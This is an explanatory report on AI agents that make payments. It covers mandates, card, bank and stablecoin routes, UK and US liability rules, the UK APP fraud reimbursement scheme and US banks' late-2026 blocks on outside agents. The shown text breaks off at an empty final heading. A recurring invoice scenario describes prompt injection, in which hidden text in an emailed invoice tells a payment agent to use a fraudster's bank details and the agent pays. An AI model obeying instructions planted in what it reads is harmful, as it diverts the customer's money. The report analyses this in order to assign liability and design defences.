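# AI agents that make payments: limits, identity checks, liability and supervision

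## How AI agents make payments and what supervision already covers

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions towards a goal a user has set. Some agents now settle suppliers' invoices, order coffee and buy cinema tickets, and the industry calls the payments they make agentic payments. The customer is the person or business whose money moves. The agent provider is the company that builds or offers the agent, and the payment firm is the bank, e-money firm or other business that holds the account or carries out the payment. Before an agent can pay, the customer gives it a mandate, which is advance permission with a defined scope, limits and duration.

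Payment law developed around payments in which a person decides to pay and proves who they are, and the bank then sends the money. Fraudsters deceive that person, but when an AI agent makes the payment, they can target the software instead. It is not settled whether the customer, a payment firm or the agent provider bears the resulting loss. In the UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (July 2026), ministers concede that the main UK payments law, the Payment Services Regulations 2017, predates AI agents and may not fully accommodate them. They ask whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability need to change.

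### Which agents are at issue

The term "agent" covers both a chatbot that explains an overdraft fee and a program that empties a current account into a savings account overnight. Sheldon Mills, who led a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for financial firms, distinguishes them by what the human still does. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles for the human. An operator uses the AI as a tool, for example to summarise product terms. A collaborator plans with the AI, for example by comparing savings products together. A consultant gives preferences while the AI works up a plan for switching provider. An approver signs off a transfer that the AI has prepared. An observer sets limits in advance, lets the AI act within them, and looks at the log afterwards.

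An operator, collaborator or consultant may get bad advice but still makes the payment personally. An approver at least confirms the payment, perhaps without reading much. The hard cases begin with the observer, because no person decides anything at the moment of payment. Mills does not predict that every service will move all the way along this spectrum, and one product can combine two points on it. For example, an agent might ask permission for payments above £1,000 and make smaller ones on its own.

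Even observer-level agents differ in how much they choose. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm's notes from a June discussion, contrasts an instruction to pay the fare whenever the customer boards a train with one to find the best price. An agent following the first instruction has almost nothing to decide, while an agent following the second picks the product, the seller and the amount.

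### One payment from instruction to recipient

The owner of a microbusiness might let an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads the supplier's name, the amount and the bank details, and checks the amount against the limit. It then creates a payment order and presents a credential, which is whatever the payment firm accepts as proof that the order has the customer's authority. The payment firm checks the credential and the balance, screens the order for fraud and sends the money to the recipient's payment firm, which credits the account. The owner learns of the payment from the bank statement or the agent's log.

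*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, Arzu Abbasova's December 2026 commentary for the London security think tank RUSI, describes a scenario in which a fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that instructs an AI agent to use new bank details. Planting instructions in material that an agent reads is known as prompt injection. The agent obeys and transfers the money, although its owner has clicked no malicious link and approved no individual payment.

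Very little in this chain malfunctioned. The amount was under the limit, the credential was genuine and the account held enough money. The agent was deceived while reading, before the payment firm received anything, and the order the firm then received differed from an honest one only in its destination. A tighter mandate would not necessarily have helped. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* gives the example of an agent told to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order. A purchase order normally records the goods and the price, so a forged invoice with the right goods and price but the wrong account could still match it.

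Lawyers used to count three actors in a retail payment: the consumer, the payment firm and the merchant. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* points out that the AI agent is a fourth. According to Mills, the agent may act hours, days or weeks after the customer set its limits.

### Three routes for the money

The payment route determines what the agent holds and who can undo a mistake. An agent can pay by card, by bank transfer or from a stablecoin wallet, and it can start a bank transfer through open banking or with the customer's own login.

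When an agent pays by card, it receives a token instead of the real card number. The token is a substitute number that the card network can restrict to particular uses. The merchant then pulls the payment through the network like any other card payment. Card companies have moved quickly to support agent payments. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* includes a 2026 timeline that lists Visa's Agentic Ready programme in March, with the UK and Europe in its first phase, and American Express's ACE in April, the first card scheme to include purchase protection specific to agents.

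A bank transfer works the other way, with the payer's side pushing the money out. An agent can start one through open banking, the system under which UK banks must give licensed third parties access to an account if the customer consents. The customer consents by clicking "approve", and Mills concludes that this model cannot accommodate an agent acting over days or weeks. The government plans a new right of access for variable recurring payments, which look closer to what an agent needs because the customer gives a standing permission under which amounts and dates can vary.

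The cruder way to let an agent start a bank transfer is to give it the customer's own login. The session then looks like the customer's, and the bank cannot reliably tell that software is operating it.

The last route is a wallet of stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of an ordinary currency. Whoever controls the wallet's cryptographic key can send the tokens at any hour without a bank. Clifford Chance describes stablecoins, mostly in US dollars, as the current default for settling payments between machines. PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that agents increasingly use cryptocurrency to buy digital services. UK payment regulation does not yet cover stablecoin transfers, although the government intends to extend it to stablecoins issued in the UK or under a foreign regime it recognises.

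| Route | What the agent holds | Who moves the money | Where the customer turns after a bad payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card token | A restricted substitute for the card number | The merchant pulls it | The card issuer, which can dispute the charge |
| Bank transfer, through open banking | Access through a licensed firm | The customer's bank pushes it | The bank, under the rules on unauthorised payments or fraud |
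| Bank transfer, with a shared login | The customer's own password or session | The customer's bank pushes it | The bank, which may object that the customer gave the login away |
| Stablecoin wallet | A cryptographic key | The wallet sends it directly | Often nobody with a legal duty to refund |

The invoice fraud would normally involve a bank transfer, since small firms usually pay suppliers that way. Sending new bank details would not divert a payment from an agent that could pay only by card, and only to merchants the card network had already admitted. If the agent paid from a stablecoin wallet, the fraudster would send a different wallet address instead, and the money would be harder to recover.

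### How much people use them

The largest figure comes from China, where Alipay, Ant Group's payment app, announced in February 2026 that its AI Pay service had handled more than 120 million transactions in one week. Ant Group (2026) later gave the dates as 5 to 11 February and said the service had passed 100 million users by 23 February.

Alipay's week of more than 120 million AI payments fell during a giveaway. Deep News' *Alipay's AI Payment Service Processes Over 120 Million Transactions* reports that the service took off after the Qwen app, Alibaba's AI assistant, launched a Lunar New Year campaign of free orders. Electronic Payments International, a trade publication, later reported a running total of 300 million. If both numbers are right, that week accounted for about two-fifths of all the payments the service had made by then. Many were for bubble tea, coffee and cinema tickets,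 which people can order by voice. A customer who asks aloud for a coffee is much closer to an approver than to an observer.

Executives in the business make little use of AI payments themselves. 李 (2026), in *AI支付进入“ChatGPT时刻”？* (in English, "Has AI payment entered its 'ChatGPT moment'?"), describes a September panel in Shanghai with senior figures from Ant, Mastercard, Alibaba and the phone maker Oppo. Only Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, had ever paid through an AI, spending a little over 40 yuan on nuts and seaweed. Han said he would let an agent pay at most 200 yuan (under £25) in the coming year.

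Western evidence is thinner and concerns shopping more than paying. In PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026), Ryan McInerney of Visa says that consumers shop with AI but do not yet let agents control payment. The department store John Lewis told Reuters in September 2026 that AI agents accounted for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier. RUSI cites this as a sign of the shift, though the figure covers searches, not payments. In stablecoin payments, x402, a protocol that lets software request and make payments, had reportedly carried over 150 million transactions by June. Clifford Chance adds that volumes had since fallen materially, and roundtable participants wondered whether incentives had produced the early numbers. OpenAI had also withdrawn its instant checkout pilot.

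The polling company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK holders of everyday bank accounts for the Mills Review in April 2026. In the survey, 36% said they would use AI that assists them with their finances, 30% would use AI that acts with their permission, and 20% would use AI that acts autonomously within goals they had set, while 24% said nothing would persuade them. The questions were about hypothetical products, but a fifth of account holders is still a large share to be open to something that hardly exists in Britain yet. Only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to redress after acting on financial advice from a general-purpose chatbot.

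### Three kinds of supervision

Payment supervision in the UK consists of several jobs, often done by the same regulator. The FCA's *Regulatory Priorities* (2026) for payment firms has separate headings for the treatment of customers, the integrity of the financial system and the safety of customers' money. These correspond roughly to conduct, anti-money-laundering and prudential supervision.

Prudential supervision is concerned with whether a firm can absorb losses and return what it owes. It requires firms to hold capital and liquid assets, and it requires payment firms to safeguard customers' funds by segregating or insuring them in case the firm fails. Capital rules work whether or not a person approves each payment, but prudential supervision does assume that customers are slow to move their money. Mills cites an FCA estimate that around £300bn sits in low-interest accounts. He suggests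 that agents could overcome customers' inertia, and warns that this could make deposits a less stable source of funding for banks. Prudential rules also bind only firms inside the regulatory perimeter, the legal line around activities that need a financial licence, so an unlicensed agent provider does not have to hold capital against its agent's mistakes.

The reliance on a human decision is clearest in conduct supervision, which deals with how firms treat customers. Strong customer authentication requires customers to prove their identity with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, to show that the right person is present. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers it ill suited to an agent that makes many payments for one consumer. The government has already committed to begin revoking the authentication regulations so that the FCA can write more flexible rules. The Consumer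 Duty, which obliges firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, works partly by giving people information they can use. For example, a scam warning is meant to make a person hesitate, but an agent may process it as more text.

Two further conduct tools deal with authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal deceives a payer into sending a transfer. The first allows a payment firm to hold a suspicious transfer for up to 72 hours if it needs time to contact the customer. In the invoice case, this could still work if the bank's call reached the owner rather than the agent, because the owner, though unaware of the payment, could telephone the supplier. The second is compulsory reimbursement, which has covered consumers, charities and microbusinesses since October 2024. It applies where a fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", and it is unsettled whether that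 wording extends to software.

Under anti-money-laundering supervision, know-your-customer (KYC) rules require firms to identify their customers and the people who own or control them. Firms must also watch for suspicious patterns and report them. These checks are all tied to a person or a company. Mills notes that the UK has no defined identity for agents and no register of their operators, so a firm cannot tell a customer's agent from an impersonator. Less has changed on the receiving side, because a payment firm still had a duty to check who opened the account named in the hidden text.

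The FCA has begun to address the gaps but has not yet made new rules. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported in October that the regulator planned a framework for agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The following month, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's summary, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), a regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for the AI they use, including AI from a supplier, and calling itself a technology provider does not exempt a company from needing a licence. Firms should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from agents, and what liabilities they would take on if they did.

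### What a loss rule does

The most familiar purpose of a rule about who bears a loss is to compensate the victim. If the microbusiness gets its £900 back within days, it can pay the real supplier, who is still waiting to be paid.

The rule also gives someone a reason to prevent the next loss. For example, when UK victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud are reimbursed, the sending and receiving payment firms split the cost equally, up to £85,000 a claim (Freshfields, 2026). The sending firm therefore has a reason to check unusual transfers more closely, and the receiving firm has a reason to check who opens accounts.

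In the economics of law, the least-cost avoider is the party who can prevent a loss at the lowest cost, an idea that goes back to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the expected loss it removes. In an invented version of the invoice case, the average invoice is £800 and one in a thousand is a successful fraud, so the expected loss is 80p an invoice. The owner could catch every fraud by checking each invoice by hand, but five minutes at £15 an hour costs £1.25, more than the expected loss. The bank could compare the payee with past payments for 5p and catch half, a net saving of 35p. The agent provider could filter out hidden text for 2p and catch nine in ten, a net saving of 70p. On these figures, the provider is the least-cost avoider. If its filter caught only a third of the attacks, its net saving would drop to about 25p and the bank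 would be the least-cost avoider instead. Identifying the least-cost avoider therefore requires evidence of how well each defence works, and the answer can change as agents improve.

Finally, a loss rule can assign losses to a party that can insure against them. A microbusiness cannot predict whether it will lose £900 this year, but a firm that handles millions of payments can estimate its losses and either set money aside and spread the cost over its prices, or buy insurance. Clifford Chance record a suggestion that agents making higher-value payments should carry insurance, and 李 mentions that Ant's international arm launched a guarantee against agent losses in September. Insurance works best when losses are independent, so hidden text that fooled every copy of a popular agent at once would be a much worse risk to insure.

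These purposes can conflict. A customer who always gets the money back has less reason to choose a careful agent or set a tight limit. Regulators can easily make banks pay because they already supervise them. One concern at the Clifford Chance roundtable was that costs would therefore accumulate on regulated firms while technology companies remained outside regulation. Contracts can later shift some of the burden, and Freshfields suggests that payment firms agree to share risk with agent developers. If a firm can't tell who would pay for an outside agent's mistake, Mills expects it to demand its own confirmation from a human at every step, so the human would go back to approving the agent's actions instead of observing them.

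## The view that the customer who chose the agent bears the loss

Several large US banks hold customers responsible for what an outside AI agent does in their accounts. An outside agent is one built by a company other than the bank, such as a general-purpose assistant the customer subscribes to. In October and November 2026, these banks blocked outside agents, rewrote their terms, or both. US law gives them some support, because it protects a customer whose card is stolen much more than one who hands the card to someone else. It is unsettled whether giving a password to software is like handing a card to a person.

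### The banks' case

Kelvin Chen is head of policy at the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for US retail banks. In *Who's liable when a customer's AI agent authorizes the wrong payment?* (2026), an article by the banking software company Backbase, Chen imagines giving someone his payment cards to buy a sandwich, and the person buys a Tesla instead. Chen says he could not then ask the bank for his money back, because he had handed over the cards.

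The user picks the AI agent, decides what it may do and gives it access to an account. The bank may know nothing about the arrangement until a payment order arrives. If the bank had to refund every payment that went wrong, the user would have less reason to choose carefully.

The bank also cannot see what the customer told the agent to do. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) covers a November panel on this problem at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company that large banks own. An order for $400 headphones looks the same to the bank whether the customer set a limit of $500 or $50. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a January white paper based on a two-day symposium, banks may therefore struggle to detect a hijacked agent, explain to a customer what the agent did, or resolve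 a dispute. Banks' fraud checks are also less useful than usual. For example, a bank might flag a payment that starts far from the customer's home, but a legitimate agent may run on a cloud server anywhere.

Banks also expect to receive the complaints no matter who is at fault. Chen points out that almost every way of paying ultimately relies on a bank. In May 2026, OpenAI began letting some ChatGPT subscribers connect their accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions, none of which had built the product. If those institutions had to refund customers for its errors, they would be paying for defects that only OpenAI could fix.

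Refunds would also draw banks into arguments about whether an agent had chosen well. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight with one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The ticket meets every condition the traveller set, but the traveller could argue that the request implied a connection long enough to make. A bank that received the refund claim would have to decide whether the traveller was right.

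Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, put the case more bluntly on the bank's earnings call of 13 October. He said that unrestricted access by outside agents would expose customers and the bank to unacceptable risks, according to *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026). He also warned customers that responsibility for misuse could shift once they give an agent access, according to a social media post that 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reproduced in *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers*, though the article's headline omits the "could".

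The Consumer Bankers Association is more cautious than Dimon in its white paper. It calls the legal rule that might make customers bear these losses a "trap", and does not argue that they should bear them. It reports that bankers at the symposium accepted that they share responsibility with the AI industry for protecting customers. For now, it prefers a set of private rules, like those of the card networks, that would bind agent developers and merchants as well as banks.

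### What happens when a customer gives access away

Regulation E, which implements the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. Actual authority means permission that the consumer actually gave.

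The consumer's share of an unauthorised loss depends on how quickly they report it. If a thief steals a debit card and takes $3,000, the consumer loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if they report it later but within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. A consumer who reports later still also bears the full loss from any transfers after the 60 days that an earlier report would have prevented. These limits apply unless the bank can prove that the consumer authorised the transfer.

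The caps do not apply if the consumer gave the other person the access device, the regulation's term for a card, code or other means of getting into the account. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, if a relative or colleague has the consumer's permission to make transfers and goes beyond it, the consumer is fully liable for those transfers until he or she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Chen's story about the Tesla is based on this rule.

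Goodwin considers it largely settled whether the customer or the bank bears the loss. It says customers who share their login, whether with a person or an AI, bear the consequences unless the bank broke its own security procedures or knew that the customer had withdrawn permission. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for banks, calls the application of the access-device exception to AI agents "unclear, at best", even though Goodwin's reading would favour banks. The rule is therefore probably less settled than Goodwin suggests.

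The exception helps banks because it changes what they have to prove. Banks carry the burden of proof in a dispute, and a bank that cannot see the customer's instruction will find it hard to prove that the customer authorised a particular payment. Under the exception, the bank only has to show that the customer gave the agent access, and its login records may be enough for that.

Credit cards come under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, and its Regulation Z. These cap a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but the cap does not apply if the person who used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct makes it reasonable for others to believe that the user has permission. Goodwin thinks apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. However, cardholders can dispute a purchase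 that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss. A customer whose agent bought the wrong laptop by credit card therefore has an argument that someone whose agent sent a bank transfer does not have.

### Whether the exception reaches a manipulated agent

The exception applies to a "person" to whom the consumer gave access. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A consumer could therefore argue that typing a password into an agent does not give a person access, so the exception does not apply and the bank must refund the loss above the cap.

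Banks have two replies. The first is that the agent provider is an organisation, and a customer who enters a password into the provider's service has given it to the provider. This argument is weaker for a customer who runs an agent on a home computer. The second is that an agent that is not a person must be a tool, and a consumer who pays with a tool has initiated the payment personally. The transfer would then fall outside the definition of an unauthorised transfer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, similarly allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what the agents did.

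So a consumer could persuade a court that software is not a person and still lose. To win, the consumer would probably also need the court to find that the fraudster initiated the transfer by planting the text that the agent followed. That reasonably describes the invoice fraud, but it stretches the word "initiated", because the fraudster never accessed the account.

The commentary also protects consumers when someone obtains an access device from them through fraud or robbery. If a consumer enters a bank password into a fake shopping agent published by a criminal, the criminal has obtained access by fraud, so the caps still protect the consumer. The case is different when someone uses hidden text to trick a genuine agent. The consumer gave the agent access voluntarily, and nobody used fraud to obtain it, because the deception came later and targeted the agent.

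Stolen logins are the clearest problem for the banks' position. Suppose a genuine agent leaks a customer's password and a thief uses it. The customer gave access to the agent provider, not the thief, who has no more authority than someone who finds a debit card in the street. The commentary on Regulation E does not let a bank increase a consumer's liability because of negligence, so the bank could not rely on the argument that the customer was careless to trust the agent. Even a consumer who writes a PIN on the card keeps the protection of the liability caps, and it is hard to see why one who trusts a well-known agent should be treated more harshly.

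Banks cannot contract out of these rules either. Section 914 of the Act bars any agreement that waives a right the Act gives consumers. If the law treats a theft as unauthorised, a clause that calls it authorised does not change the consumer's rights. However, a customer who reads in the clause that the loss is theirs may never make a claim.

The table sets out how Regulation E would probably apply to a consumer's bank account.

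| What goes wrong | Who makes the transfer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands and overspends | The agent, with access the consumer gave it | The consumer bears the loss until the bank receives notice |
| Hidden text redirects a genuine agent | The agent, with access the consumer gave it | Probably the same, though the fraudster's role leaves room for argument |
| A thief steals the login from the agent | The thief | Unauthorised, so the caps probably apply |
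| The consumer trusts a fake agent | The criminal who runs it | Unauthorised, so the caps apply |

Courts may soon have to decide some of these questions. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. One participant at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium worried about which disputes would come first, because a case with unusually bad facts can produce a bad rule for everyone else.

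### Why a business has weaker protection

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. It does not cover business accounts, however small the business. Business payment orders come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form.

Article 4A starts from the security procedure that the bank and the customer agreed on. This might require a password and a one-time code for each order, and a phone call from the bank before it pays a new recipient. Goodwin explains that if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody at the business authorised it. The customer's liability is not capped at $50.

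A business can escape this result by proving that the order did not come from anyone it had trusted with its payments or anyone who had got in through its systems. That protects a business when the breach happened at the bank, but it would help very little if the business itself had connected an agent to the account and the agent had sent the order. The business would have a better chance if the bank had skipped a step in the agreed security procedure. For example, if the agreement required a telephone call before any payment to a new account and the bank never made the call, the bank loses the protection of the procedure.

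Consumer law puts the burden of proof on the bank, caps the consumer's liability and bans waivers. A business, even one with a single employee, lacks these protections and has to rely on the security procedure it accepted when it opened the account, probably without negotiating any of it.

### What the banks did in October and November 2026

JPMorgan was among the first large banks to announce a block. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, relays reporting by the Financial Times and CNBC on the restrictions. JPMorgan will keep outside agents out of its systems until the tools it is building to protect customers are ready. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. Citi does not let outside agents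 log in or make transactions, although customers can still give certain open banking providers read-only access. Chastain (2026), in *Major Banks Restrict AI Agents Amid Fears of Unauthorized Transactions*, reports that Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo also have restrictions.

A bank can block an agent only if it can recognise it as one. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* cites an Axios report that major banks were detecting unvetted agents inside customers' accounts. In many cases customers had given the agent their username and password, which breaks the bank's terms of service. The banks' terms therefore matter most to customers whose agents get past the block.

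Citi, PNC, Citizens, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan and Bank of America have changed those terms to limit their responsibility for outside agents, according to *Banks warn customers* (Mark, 2026), a blog post that draws on TechCrunch's reporting. Under Citi's terms, if an agent exposes a customer's login and a thief uses it to move money, the bank may treat the transfers as authorised. Under Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on 24 November, customers use outside agents at their own risk. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) also describes the update as making customers responsible for what their agents do with their money.

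*Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) describes customers as bearing the loss whether the agent makes a mistake or someone hacks it. Regulation E treats these two events differently. If the agent makes a mistake, the banks can rely on the exception for access the customer granted. If a thief uses a leaked login, Citi's reported clause seems to conflict with both the negligence rule and the ban on waivers. Mark notes that it is unsettled whether the new terms can get around the regulation.

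The new terms reportedly advise customers to keep written proof if they revoke an agent's access. This is useful advice because a consumer remains liable for transactions by someone they gave access to until the bank is told that the permission has ended. Switching the agent off in its own settings may therefore not be enough. The consumer should also tell the bank and keep a copy of the message.

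### Motives and reactions

Banks have another reason to keep agents out. They would lose cheap deposits if agents moved customers' idle cash to wherever it earns most. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, puts the average rate on US checking accounts at 0.1% and warns that assistants could sweep the money into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings.

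This affects how much weight to give the blocks as evidence of danger, though it does not make the liability argument wrong. A fraudster gains nothing when money moves between a customer's own accounts, so a bank worried only about losses from manipulation could let agents make those transfers, while a bank worried about losing deposits would object to them. Bank of America's insistence that a human approve money leaving an account would address both concerns.

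Regulators have reacted differently to banks blocking agents and to terms that hold customers liable. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the blocks, and that officials thought the law might need to be clearer about how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable. A regulator can consistently support a bank's decision to block agents and still question whether customers should pay when an agent gets through.

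Federal rules offered little guidance before the dispute began. In April 2026, the three federal banking agencies revised their guidance on how banks manage the risks of their models, but excluded generative and agentic AI, calling the technology "novel and rapidly evolving". Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general urged Congress in September to take the opposite approach. Including AI in the guidance would have helped only in part, because the guidance covers models that banks use, and the agents in this dispute belong to the banks' customers.

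The banks' position creates a commercial risk for fintechs, the financial technology companies that build payment agents. 24/7 Wall St. argues that if consent to an agent also means liability for it, these companies face legal exposure they have not priced in. According to PYMNTS, a New York enforcement attorney at The Clearing House's conference went further and said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

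The Consumer Bankers Association now puts more stress on clear rules than it did in January, when its paper suggested that immediate changes to the law might be unnecessary. Its later article, *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, argues that AI needs the kind of clarity that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act once gave to electronic payments. The comparison is awkward for the view that customers should bear the loss, because by the association's own account, the Act helped electronic payments grow because consumers knew that their losses were limited.

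### The invoice case

If the customer who chose the agent bears the loss, the microbusiness owner loses £900 and still owes the real supplier. The owner picked the agent and connected it to the account, and the bank received a valid order. A US business would probably get the same result under Article 4A if its bank followed the agreed security procedure.

The owner could try to recover the money from the agent provider. Goodwin thinks such claims will depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many consumers would succeed with such small claims, because legal costs can be substantial and most online services use arbitration clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group. A business owner with £900 at stake would face much the same problem.

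There is a case for leaving part of the loss with the customer, who controls how much is at risk. A customer who lowers the agent's limit from £1,000 to £300 cuts the maximum loss from one forged invoice by 70%. Giving the agent a separate account with a small balance also limits the loss from a series of forgeries. The customer is also best placed to decide how much the business can afford to lose. A modest excess, like the $50 in Regulation E, would preserve some of the customer's incentive to limit the risk without leaving them to bear the whole loss.

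Banks cannot currently see customers' instructions, but that may also change. Goodwin reports that Visa now requires companies that offer agent payments to register with its network, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. If banks could consult such records for transfers as well as card payments, they could no longer argue that they could not have known what the customer wanted.

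The view's main weakness is that the customer can rarely detect or prevent the manipulation. Chen chose someone he knew and could judge, and he would notice the purchase of a Tesla at once. The microbusiness owner has no practical way to test whether one agent resists hidden text better than another, and cannot see the text when opening the invoice. Checking the bank details on every invoice by hand would catch the fraud, but that is the work the owner bought the agent to do. Notifying the bank would come too late, because the owner has no reason to withdraw the agent's permission until the real supplier asks why nobody has paid.

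## The view that banks and payment firms should reimburse the customer

UK payment firms already have to refund many customers who are deceived outside the firms' systems. The compulsory scheme for authorised push payment (APP) fraud began on 7 October 2024. Under it, the customer's bank must usually repay the money within days and can then recover half from the firm that held the criminal's account.

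The same reasoning extends to AI agents. Neither the microbusiness owner nor the two payment firms could see the hidden text in the invoice. But the owner's bank could have noticed that a payment to a regular supplier was going to an unfamiliar account, and the receiving firm had opened that account for a fraudster. However, the UK scheme as written probably does not cover a payment in which the criminal deceived only software.

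### How a claim works

Parliament required the scheme in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 and left the details to the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees the UK's main payment networks. The regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) collects the guidance. The rules apply to Faster Payments, the network that carries most UK bank transfers, and to CHAPS, which people mainly use for large transfers such as house purchases. Individuals, charities with an annual income below £1m, and microenterprises can claim. A microenterprise is a business with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2m.

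The scheme covers only payments between UK accounts, including transfers started through open banking. It does not cover complaints about poor goods from a genuine supplier, or losses where the victim moves money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and pays the fraudster from there.

The victim has up to 13 months after the final payment to report the fraud to their own bank. The bank then has two hours to alert the receiving firm, which may still be able to freeze some of the money. The victim's bank alone decides the claim, and it has five business days to pay. It can pause this period while it waits for certain information, but it must close the claim by the end of the 35th business day. If the bank rejects the claim, it must give the victim written reasons, and the victim can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable.

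The bank does not have to refund more than £85,000 per claim, and it may deduct an excess of up to £100. The excess is meant to keep customers careful, and the bank cannot apply it to a customer whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. After the bank refunds the customer, it can collect half of the refund from the receiving firm.

Reimbursement has two exceptions. A customer who took part in the fraud gets nothing, and the bank can refuse one who was grossly negligent. Gross negligence means a significant degree of carelessness in one of four duties: to heed a specific warning from the bank or a national authority, to report the fraud promptly, to answer reasonable questions about the claim, and to agree to a police report. The bank has to prove the negligence and cannot use its terms and conditions to shift that burden, so UK banks have less room to refuse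 claims than the US banks that rewrote their terms.

### What the scheme has done

According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), victims got back £316m in the scheme's first 18 months, to the end of March 2026. That was 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified. Consumers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified. The average refund was about £1,050 per qualifying claim, so the £900 invoice fraud would be an ordinary case. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected 3% because the customer had not taken enough care.

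The 88% figure excludes claims that firms judged ineligible. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compares refunds with all confirmed losses from this type of fraud, including many that the scheme does not cover. On that measure, the share refunded rose from 54% before the scheme to 65% after it. Individual firms refunded between 21% and 94%, although some of the variation comes from how they record claims.

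The scheme was also meant to prevent fraud, and there is fairly good evidence that it did. Frontier Economics estimates that the value of these scams over Faster Payments was 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73m a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. The rule applied to every firm from the same date, so Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison and looked instead at which firms improved. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most, and some did not cut it at all. Firms with unusually bad figures might have improved somewhat anyway, but this pattern is what one would expect if liability caused the change.

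Interviews with the firms support this reading. Before the scheme, many large banks refunded their own customers under a voluntary code, but a firm that received stolen money generally paid nothing. Once receiving firms owed half of the refund, they worked harder to find mule accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money. One firm outside the old code told the evaluators that its new liability had prompted a review led by its chief executive. It then introduced machine-learning models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast.

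The evaluation estimates that prevention, claims handling and reporting cost firms an extra £44m to £56m a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17m to £29m. Some criminals also seem to have moved to payments outside the scheme. Losses to international transfer scams rose from £21m in 2023 to £60m in 2025. If the scheme caused all of that increase, and if scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the net benefit would be between minus £4m and £8m. Frontier Economics still think the net benefit is probably positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the scheme.

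More recent industry figures are less encouraging. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) cites data from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, that show APP fraud losses rose 22% year on year to £316m in the first half of 2026. (The total refunded under the scheme is the same by coincidence.) UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes it, which can be long after the payment, and includes international transfers. Some of the rise may therefore come from old investment scams or payments the scheme does not cover. But the evaluation's data end in September 2025, so they don't rule out a return to growth in fraud since then.

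### Whether the scheme covers a deceived agent

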